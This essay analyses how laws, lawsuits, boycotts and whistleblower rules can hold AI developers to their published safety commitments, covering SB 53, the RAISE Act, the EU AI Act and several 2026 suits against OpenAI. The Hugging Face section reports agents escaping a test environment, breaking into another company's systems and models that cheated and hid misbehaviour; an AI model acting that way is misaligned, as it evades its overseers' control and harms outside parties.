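A new law may take years, but several existing laws can already make a developer liable for breaking its commitments. Using them also takes far fewer people than a boycott. One campaign group can file a complaint, and if a state attorney general takes it up, the state pays for the case. The group then loses control, because the attorney general decides whether to sue, what to ask for and when to settle.

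### How a promise becomes a legal duty

A safety promise on a developer's website is usually not a contract, so nobody can sue simply because the developer broke it. Breaking the promise can still have consequences under four kinds of law.

Consumer law is the most widely available basis for a complaint or lawsuit, since every American state bans deceptive business practices. In Florida, the test is whether a statement or omission would probably mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. A developer that advertises that it tests every model, and then skips the tests, could easily violate this standard. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a developer that meant it and later changed its mind did not mislead anyone when it made the promise.

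Most companies that openly withdraw a commitment are protected from claims of deception. To attack the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment as deceptive, critics would probably have to show that the company never intended to pause. They could also argue that customers had given something up because they relied on the old promise. The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which had collected customers' personal details under a promise not to share them, then changed its policy and rented them out. Claude's subscribers, however, had handed over nothing that the pause commitment protected.

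Charity law requires organisations that raised money for a stated public purpose to keep using their assets for that purpose. Usually only an attorney general can enforce this requirement. Among the leading developers, it matters mainly for OpenAI, which began as a charity.

Securities law protects people who buy shares, in private sales as well as on the stock market. A private investor generally has to prove that the developer deceived buyers knowingly or recklessly, which is harder than showing that a public offering document was false. Campaign groups can rarely sue under this law, because the right to sue belongs to investors who lost money.

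The newest route relies on statutes that require developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), three states have laws on the most advanced models: California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026.

### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

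A large developer must publish a framework on ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must comply with what it has published.

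| Duty of a large frontier developer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year |
| Publish a changed framework, with reasons | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Publish a report on a new model, including its risk assessments and the role of outside testers | Before or at release |
| Send the state a summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
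| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The duty in the second row lets a developer withdraw almost any commitment. Anthropic would have met this duty when it removed its pause commitment, even if the commitment had been part of its legal framework, because it published the new policy and its reasons the same day. A developer can also loosen a rule just before releasing a model that would have broken it, as long as it publishes the change in time.

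Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption does not cover a failure to follow the framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignores its duties faces no fine under it. It is unclear how a court would count violations. Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro report 22 days late in 2025, before the law existed. If the law had applied, a court might have counted that delay as one violation or as 22.

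Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office only has to review reports from developers. A campaign group with evidence that a developer has violated its framework can write to the attorney general, who has no duty to respond.

### The fines and the gain from an early release

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives private citizens no right to sue. According to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own framework. The state seems to be preparing to enforce the act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James is hiring a dedicated team, and that large developers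 must pay towards the cost of state oversight. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the European Union's AI Act to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine when a developer fails in a duty under the Act, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, but breaking a promise is not an offence in itself. However, many developers rely on the Act's code of practice to show that they meet those duties, and a developer that signed the code and then ignored its own framework would lose its easiest defence. Companies that build products on a model can formally complain to the Commission, and a panel of independent scientists can send it an alert.

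In the earlier invented example, a developer gained $500 million by releasing a model without the tests it had promised, and faced a 40% chance of punishment. The table shows what it would take under each law to cancel that gain, assuming maximum fines. It includes the general consumer laws that California and Florida have used against OpenAI.

| Law | Maximum fine | Needed if punishment is certain | Needed if its chance is 40% |
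|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1m per violation | 500 violations | 1,250 violations |
| RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m per violation | 168 violations | 418 violations |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover | Turnover of $16.7bn | Turnover of $41.7bn |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, per defendant | 200,000 violations | 500,000 violations |
| Florida's deceptive practices law | $10,000 per wilful violation | 50,000 violations | 125,000 violations |

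Skipping the tests for one model would probably amount to a handful of violations, so penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act could reach only a few million dollars. A developer earning $5 billion a quarter takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. On that developer's annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, more than the gain from skipping the tests. But with a 40% chance of punishment, the developer would expect to pay only $240 million even if regulators imposed the maximum, which they seldom do.

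The consumer laws set small fines per violation, but a court can count each misleading advertisement or each customer as a violation. California won about $302 million this way from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Florida's attorney general says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, so a court that counted users could realistically find 50,000 violations. A careless sentence in an advertisement could therefore cost a developer far more than breaking its own safety framework.

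### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

SB 53 had its first public test about a month after it took effect. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides of the dispute.

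The dispute is over a clause, described by OpenAI as "ambiguous", that calls for safeguards against deception and sabotage in models rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI had written in the safety report published with the model that they were necessary only when that risk arose "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning long periods of independent work. OpenAI was confident that it had complied with the law.

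Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own staff's judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the company's internal results, which the attorney general could demand.

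Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the episode especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI could have written any plan it liked and amended it before the release. Johnston's argument is the stronger one, since a developer that notices an unclear rule can fix it first. A judge might still hesitate to fine a company over an unclear text, because courts tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading.

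The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, there appears to have been no public enforcement action over the release, so OpenAI's interpretation stands by default. This may be partly because the maximum penalty is small, and the state could spend more on expert witnesses than it would recover. If so, developers have learned that they can exploit an unclear clause fairly safely. The Midas Project filed its complaint quickly and at little cost, but a complaint deters a developer only to the extent that the developer expects an official to act on it.

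### OpenAI's restructuring

Critics had more success when OpenAI needed official approval. The company was founded as a charity in 2015, promising to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In December 2024 it proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue profit alongside a stated mission. The plan would remove the cap on investors' profits and end the charity's control of the business.

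OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object. Campaigners had no right to sue, but they could try to persuade them. In *California AG Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status*, the consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate. A coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic leaders then sent him a 29-page petition. It accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable duties and letting private interests, above all Microsoft, profit from a public good, according to techyes' *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*.

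In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The restructuring went ahead that October on negotiated terms:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It holds about 26% of the shares.
- A safety committee of the foundation can order the company to hold back a model.
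- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.

The officials had a very credible threat. According to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its profit cap by early 2026. An attorney general could have put that $20 billion at risk by opposing the plan in court, which would have taken some lawyers' time. Campaigners, who supplied arguments and public attention, needed to convince only two officials.

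How much the campaign added is uncertain, because the attorneys general were already responsible for supervising charities and Elon Musk, an early backer of the company, was suing over the same change. The foundation's control of the company is also weaker than it sounds, because almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Investors got what they most wanted, the removal of the profit cap. Even so, a body that can stop a release is a stronger safeguard than any in a developer's voluntary framework, provided its members are willing to use that power.

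California may also be able to enforce the agreement later. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a POLITICO article, describes it as binding and mentions a committee that reviews each model's safety and security. If OpenAI had made the same promise only in a blog post, it could have deleted the post.

### Florida's suit

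On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally on ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The suit is mostly about harm to users, such as teenagers whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged to kill themselves, but it also cites several broken promises.

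OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Uthmeier alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest machines, before the company dissolved it. He also alleges that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cutting months of safety testing to a week, although its Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation.

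Both allegations would damage OpenAI if true, but consumer law fits one better than the other. The statements Uthmeier lists as deceptive include claims that ChatGPT is safe and adequately tested, which a parent choosing a chatbot might well rely on. The list omits the 20% pledge. Few subscribers had heard of it, so it serves mainly as evidence that the company put profit before safety.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida seeks fines, damages, the surrender of profits and court orders changing how the company operates. No campaign group appears to have started the case, but outsiders gathered most of its material. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, draws on a *New Yorker* investigation based on more than a hundred interviews, lawsuits by bereaved families, and studies by child-safety groups. He also quotes testimony and a diary that became public in Musk's case against OpenAI.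 A lawsuit can therefore supply evidence for later ones even if it fails.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

On 3 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Sam Altman. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect staff who reported wrongdoing, and stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They cited consumer and privacy laws but no safety commitment that OpenAI had published.

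The letter could not compel OpenAI to stop the tests. Its request for records had the main practical force, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. The signatories gave up almost nothing by sending it. All fifteen were Republicans, while Bonta, the official who went furthest, was a Democrat. This suggests that developers cannot escape this kind of pressure by waiting for the other party to win.

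Bonta opened an investigation in September and on 30 September sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for information. He sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his central claim, that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. He alleges that the company was training models that cheated, hid their misbehaviour and attacked other companies' systems. He also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

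Bonta's most damaging allegation is that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI might answer that the others were minor. But a gap between private and public records is the kind of evidence consumer law needs, and scorecards built on published documents cannot provide it.

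OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer had found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in. The first point is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it does not answer the charge of misleading the public, which depends on what OpenAI told people.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the return of money wrongly taken from customers, and any profits from the conduct. The total fine depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted only the 53 or so incidents that OpenAI allegedly kept quiet, the fines would come to about $265,000. If it counted users, they could run into billions. Court orders might matter more than the fines. For example, a judge could require OpenAI to secure its test environments before training another model. If that delayed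 a release by three months, it would cost the hypothetical developer in the egg comparison $1.5 billion.

Neither news report mentions a claim under SB 53. The break-in is a poor fit for that law, whose "critical safety incidents" generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Bonta therefore had good reason to choose an older and broader law.

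An elected attorney general has stronger reasons to carry out a threat than most others who might punish a company. The state pays for the case, the publicity helps a political career, and the office will later deal with other companies that saw how it treated this one. OpenAI was also facing suits from at least eight states over harm to its users, so California Attorney General Rob Bonta did not have to act alone. He may still settle for modest changes, as officials often do.

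### A suit to stop new models

Four days before California sued, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed a more ambitious case in San Francisco, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

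This is the only 2026 suit described here that civil society filed, and it depends least on a broken promise. The leaders' warnings help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they were not commitments to stop. Like a boycott of all generative AI, the suit would not single out the developers that broke their commitments.

The plaintiffs also face legal obstacles. Private parties can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property, although the state's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to fight the practice it is challenging. Private plaintiffs can win court orders and the return of money, but not fines. Judges can also decline cases that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and a suit to stop a whole industry is an obvious candidate. Even so, a judge who lets part of the case go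 forward could allow the nonprofits to demand internal documents from five developers at once, which may be the most they can realistically gain. A narrower request for an order making each company follow its advertised safety policy would have had a better chance.

| Action | Promise it relies on | Who started it | What it can win, or won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring campaign, 2025 | OpenAI's charitable mission | Nonprofits and unions, through two attorneys general | Won formal nonprofit control and a safety committee that can stop releases |
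| GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, February 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Midas Project | Up to $1m per violation |
| Florida's suit, June 2026 | Claims that ChatGPT was safe and well tested | The state, using outsiders' evidence | Fines, damages, profits and court orders |
| Fifteen attorneys general's letter, August 2026 | None | The states | Preserved records |
| Nonprofits' suit, 12 November 2026 | None in particular | Public Citizen and others | An order to stop development |
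| California's suit, 16 November 2026 | Statements about safety and security | The state | Fines, repayment, profits and court orders |

### Employees as the source of evidence

Most of these cases need evidence from inside the company. Trackers and scorecards can show that a document is late or has changed, but outsiders cannot know how much computing power a safety team received. Florida's allegation about the superalignment team came from people who had worked on it, and the team's former head, Jan Leike, had written to the board that safety was coming third. Of more than 80 incidents, 27 were allegedly disclosed, so the public may see only a third of what investigators can find.

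In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and only weak duties to share what they knew. The California Assembly quoted the letter at the start of its analysis of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. SB 53, a less strict law, then gave whistleblowers legal protection in California.

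SB 53 bars developers from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

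The rules of proof favour the employee. A dismissed employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, to a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order the developer to reverse the punishment while the case continues, and can make it pay a successful employee's legal fees.

These rules reduce what employees risk by reporting a breach. Suppose a researcher with a $600,000 salary and $2 million in unvested shares expects a 30% chance of losing the job for reporting one. The expected loss, counting the shares and one year's salary, is $780,000. If the researcher believes a court would restore 80% of the loss, it falls to $156,000. That is still a lot to risk when the fine is at most $1 million and goes to the state.

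SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to see a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and breaking a promise may not be illegal. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or a campaign group. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism would therefore be a problem even for a covered employee in California who wanted to speak publicly, although the company could not use it to stop a report to the attorney general.

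Employees' reports to the state also stay mostly hidden. SB 53 exempts them, and developers' own incident reports, from public records requests. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary, with the details anonymised and combined. Customers and investors will be able to learn that employees raised concerns, but probably not about which developer, so they won't know which one to punish. An employee who wants outsiders to act still has to speak publicly, with much less protection, or hope that the attorney general sues and includes the evidence in a public complaint.

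## Ways punishment can make things worse

A sanction may leave the public less safe even if an employee speaks publicly, outsiders believe the evidence, and the penalty outweighs what the developer gained by breaking its commitment. Other developers may promise less, customers may move to a more careless company, and the developer may retaliate against its critics.

### Fewer and vaguer promises

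Outsiders can accuse a developer of breaking a promise only if it made one. Punishing broken promises therefore gives every developer a reason to promise less, or to word its promises so vaguely that nobody can prove a breach.

Sanctions for breaking safety promises can deter developers from making them. Suppose a promise would bring a developer $100 million in goodwill, mainly by helping it hire researchers who care about safety, and withdrawing the promise would cost it $400 million in sanctions. A developer that sees a 10% chance of having to withdraw expects $40 million in sanctions, so it makes the promise, but one that sees a 30% chance expects $120 million, so it doesn't.

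The penalty removes the promises that developers were least likely to keep. This is partly a benefit, because outsiders can trust the remaining promises more. But a careful developer may also see a 30% chance of withdrawing from a promise, because AI changes quickly and the developer cannot tell which promises will still make sense in two years.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment by arguing that companies should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". A rigid promise can force a company to spend heavily for a small gain in safety. Staff then follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and people start to resent safety rules in general. Karnofsky also said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy had he foreseen the reaction. This is direct evidence that punishment discourages promises,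 though as an Anthropic employee he has an interest in milder criticism.

Karnofsky prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, because a company will work toward them to avoid the embarrassment of missing them. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to work together on filters that stop users from obtaining help with weapons. When staff considered weakening those filters, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. The stricter security goals for later models seemed so far out of reach that they created little urgency.

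If he is right, a duty to explain can restrain a company without a heavy penalty. But he concedes that such policies depend mostly on staff who take them seriously, and a developer without such staff could publish easy goals and meet them all.

Oliver Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to drop its old policy but should still be held accountable for breaking its word. These views are compatible because the company had already benefited from the promise. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Habryka says the promise made it socially acceptable for senior staff to work at Anthropic and reduced the pressure on them from critics. If developers can gain such benefits and later withdraw without penalty, they have an incentive to promise whatever sounds best.

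Companies' behaviour on climate change suggests it is reasonable to fear that punishment will discourage public promises. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies and reported that roughly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based emissions targets. Campaigners call this greenhushing. Some of these companies probably feared accusations of exaggerating their progress, but others may have feared politicians who dislike climate targets, or seen no commercial benefit in talking about them. The companies still had targets, but outsiders could not check whether they were on course.

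Critics can respond by also penalizing developers that promise nothing. In the example, suppose a developer that stays silent loses $50 million because buyers and researchers rate it lower. The developer with a 30% chance of withdrawing now expects to lose $20 million by promising and $50 million by staying silent, so it promises.

Grading every developer against the same standard also penalizes those that made no promises, if buyers use the grades. A university that awards points for published safety reports gives none to a developer that publishes none, even if it never promised to. The standard has to reward what developers do, because rewarding promises will encourage empty ones. Karnofsky similarly hopes that outsiders will compare the risk reports companies publish, and not just the wording of their policies.

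### Punishing the companies that care

Campaigners usually choose targets that have a reputation to lose. Brayden King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell found in *Good Firms, Good Targets* that activists were more likely to boycott companies with good reputations and companies that advertised their good deeds. Such companies attract more press coverage and have more reason to give in. A company with a poor reputation may behave worse and still escape attention.

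The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* shows which AI developers might escape sanctions. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey for the July 2026 edition. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were the only developers that failed, and of the five that answered, only Z.ai got a grade as low as Alibaba's.

The pattern is partly circular because a developer that doesn't answer gives graders less evidence for a good mark. Even so, a developer that won't fill in a questionnaire is unlikely to change its plans over a bad grade. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was influencing discussions inside companies and that few had wanted to take part at first. That influence is probably much stronger at the companies that answer.

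A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post saw the same bias in the reaction to Anthropic, complaining that the AI safety community was punishing the company more for breaking safety promises than it punished OpenAI for dismissing safety. If other developers notice this, they may conclude that a reputation for caring about safety brings extra trouble.

Pressing the most responsive company can still make sense if others copy it. Williams and Freund note that many developers modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, and worry that they will now also copy its retreat. One concession from Anthropic might spread further than a concession from Mistral. This only works for measures that take rivals little effort to copy, such as a new kind of report, because they have little reason to copy a measure that would slow them down.

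Campaigners can reach unresponsive developers through companies that care about their reputations, as the tomato pickers reached growers through Taco Bell. Cloud companies and app stores carry many developers' products and could require a safety report from each developer. That requirement wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a model's weights and running it on their own computers, which is how many people use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. For these models, campaigners would have to persuade the businesses that build products on them.

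### Customers and staff who move to rivals

A boycott may increase the total danger if it moves customers from a developer that skipped one test to one that runs none.

Suppose three developers share a market, and each creates some risk for every 1% it holds. One faces a boycott for breaking a promise. It has 60% of the market and creates 4 units of risk per 1%, or 3 if it restores the promise. A careful rival has 25% and creates 2 units per 1%, and a careless rival has 15% and creates 9. Total risk before the boycott is 425 units. The boycott then moves 10% of the market away from the target.

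| Where the customers go | Total risk if the target refuses to give in | Total risk if it restores the promise |
|---|---|---|
| All to the careful rival | 405 | 355 |
| Half to each rival | 440 | 390 |
| All to the careless rival | 475 | 425 |

If the target refuses to give in, the boycott lowers total risk only when fewer than two in seven of those who leave choose the careless rival. If they split evenly, the boycott reduces expected risk only if its chance of success is above 30%. King found that about a quarter of boycotts covered in the national press succeeded. At that rate, this boycott would slightly increase expected risk, from 425 to 427.5.

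Threatening a boycott works better than carrying one out. If the target restores its promise before any customers leave, the total falls to 365, lower than if half the departing customers had gone to the careless rival before the target gave in. A campaign that announces its demand before the promised action is due gives the developer a chance to comply while it still has its customers.

Market share is a crude measure of danger, because a catastrophe may depend more on who builds the most capable model than on who has the most users. Customers' money still matters because it pays for the next round of training, but the careless rival might spend it on safety or on speed. Karnofsky writes that if Anthropic paused alone, other developers would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit, and some companies just behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity. A court order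 or a wave of resignations that delayed only one developer could have the same effect.

The ChatGPT users who moved to Claude in early 2026 probably reduced the risk slightly, if the July grades are right, because Anthropic received the highest grade. Customers who leave Anthropic over the pause commitment have no higher-graded developer to join. A boycott of the most careful developer can reduce the risk only by winning a concession or persuading people to use less AI.

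Resignations can also weaken opposition inside a developer. Suppose 50 of a developer's 500 researchers would object to a skipped test, and 30 of them resign in protest. Objectors then make up just over 4% of the remaining researchers instead of 10%, so the next skipped test meets less resistance. If the 30 join a careless rival, they may make it more careful, but they will also help it build better models.

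Campaigners can reduce these harms by directing supporters to rivals that have kept the promise in question. They can also choose penalties that don't send business elsewhere. A fine takes money from the developer without giving any to a competitor. Scoring bids on safety can have the same effect if the developer cuts its price to make up for lost points and still wins the contract.

### Retaliation against critics

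A developer can also make itself harder to punish. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who runs its competitor xAI and opposed its restructuring plan. OpenAI used the case to demand documents from its critics. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* cites an NBC News report that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas.

Encode, a group with three full-time employees, had worked on California's SB 53 and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill.

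Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, received a subpoena from OpenAI at his home in Oklahoma. He said it amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal way to gather evidence. He said Encode's support for Musk and incomplete disclosure of its funding raised fair questions about whether competitors were behind Encode. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes an OpenAI lawyer raising the same concern about groups whose backers may own shares in rivals.

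OpenAI has a point that a campaign funded by a rival may serve the rival more than the public. But Encode and the Midas Project both denied having Musk's money, and Johnston said he would have answered that question if asked. Calvin's messages about a state bill would reveal little about who funded his employer. OpenAI also suspected that another critic, the chair of a group called CANI, was linked to Musk, partly because the chair's house belonged to a company named Tesla Place, but the owners of the house were an elderly couple.

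Encode refused to hand over documents, and OpenAI had not responded by October. The subpoenas didn't silence either group, and both criticised OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex a few months later. But Landymore reports that brokers refused to insure The Midas Project after news coverage tied it to the lawsuit. Johnston thought that losing insurance could limit a group's speech as effectively as intimidation. An insurer can refuse cover simply because it fears legal costs, even if the group has done nothing wrong.

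Nobody can count the groups that decided to keep quiet. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the things that unsettled nonprofit leaders. The foundation could become one of the world's largest donors, so groups hoping for a grant have another reason to be careful.

Suppose a group thinks filing a complaint against a developer is worth $20,000 to its mission, and the work costs $5,000, so it would file. If it sees a 40% chance of a subpoena that would cost $60,000 in legal fees, the expected cost rises to $29,000, and it does not file. The developer may deter the group without sending it a subpoena, because it has already sent some to others.

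If a legal fund shared by many groups paid 90% of the fees, the expected cost would fall to $7,400, and the group would file again. Groups can also publish the names of their main donors, which weakens the best argument for investigating them. Courts give some protection too, but a small group has to pay a lawyer before a court can help it. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge blocked some of OpenAI's other demands for information in the Musk case.

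Employees risk more than campaigners because the developer controls their pay. When Calvin described his subpoena, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so possibly risked his whole career. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he compared the episode to an earlier crisis over confidentiality agreements.

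In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the condition within days. Exposure can therefore defeat this kind of retaliation, but someone had to risk losing their shares first.

### Penalties that do less harm

Most of these harms are worse when critics punish every failure equally. Abreu showed that one severe penalty can deter any kind of cheating, but his result assumes that the parties are already in the game, and a developer can choose not to make a promise at all. If it expects the same boycott for a late report as for a hidden breach, it has good reason not to make either commitment. Once its report is late, the boycott gives it no further reason to avoid a worse breach.

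Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities share fisheries, forests and irrigation water, found that the lasting arrangements usually had graduated sanctions. First-time offenders paid a small fine, often less than they had gained by breaking the rule, and repeat offenders paid more. Offenders learned from the small fine that others were watching, and everyone else learned that they were not the only ones obeying. Critics of AI developers mostly can't watch them daily or eventually exclude a persistent offender, as villagers can, so the heavier penalties for repeat offenses have to come from buyers and officials.

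| What the developer does | Penalty | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a withdrawal early and gives reasons | Scorecards and recruiters stop giving it credit for its promises | A replacement promise, kept for a year |
| Misses a deadline | A public notice, then lost points in tenders | The missing document |
| Hides a breach | Large customers leave, and critics complain to an attorney general | An outside review confirms that it has fixed the problem |

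The penalty for an honest withdrawal should roughly match what the developer gained from the promise. In the first example, the penalty would be $100 million instead of $400 million. A developer with a 30% chance of withdrawing would expect to lose $30 million and gain $100 million, so it would make the promise. A developer that always intended to withdraw would gain nothing by lying. Critics can't measure goodwill precisely, but they can take it back, for example by no longer recommending the company to researchers who want to work on safety.

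Critics should also say what a developer could do to end the penalty. After Anthropic's withdrawal, they could have asked for one of the less demanding commitments that Williams and Freund suggest, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending on the company's safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic will ever make a long and costly pause, but he promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it does, which gives the company a small reward for pausing.

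A developer needs a reason to admit a breach that outsiders might never discover. Suppose it skipped a test on an internal model, and there is a 20% chance that anyone will find out. If the penalty is $500 million whether it confesses or is caught, hiding the breach costs $100 million on average, so the developer hides it. It would confess only if the penalty for confessing were less than $100 million. But that penalty must also exceed what the developer gained by skipping the test, or it could profit by skipping tests and confessing each time. If it gained $60 million, a penalty of $80 million for confessing would work. If it gained $500 million, the penalty for confessing would have to exceed $500 million, and the penalty for being caught would have to exceed $2.5 billion, which few critics could impose.

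In the United States, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the regulator can still record the violation. Deliberate violations don't qualify. Critics of AI developers could likewise reduce the penalty for a mistake that a company reports promptly and keep the full penalty for a test it chose to skip. They would need evidence from inside the company to tell the two apart, which makes retaliation against employees who provide it especially damaging.
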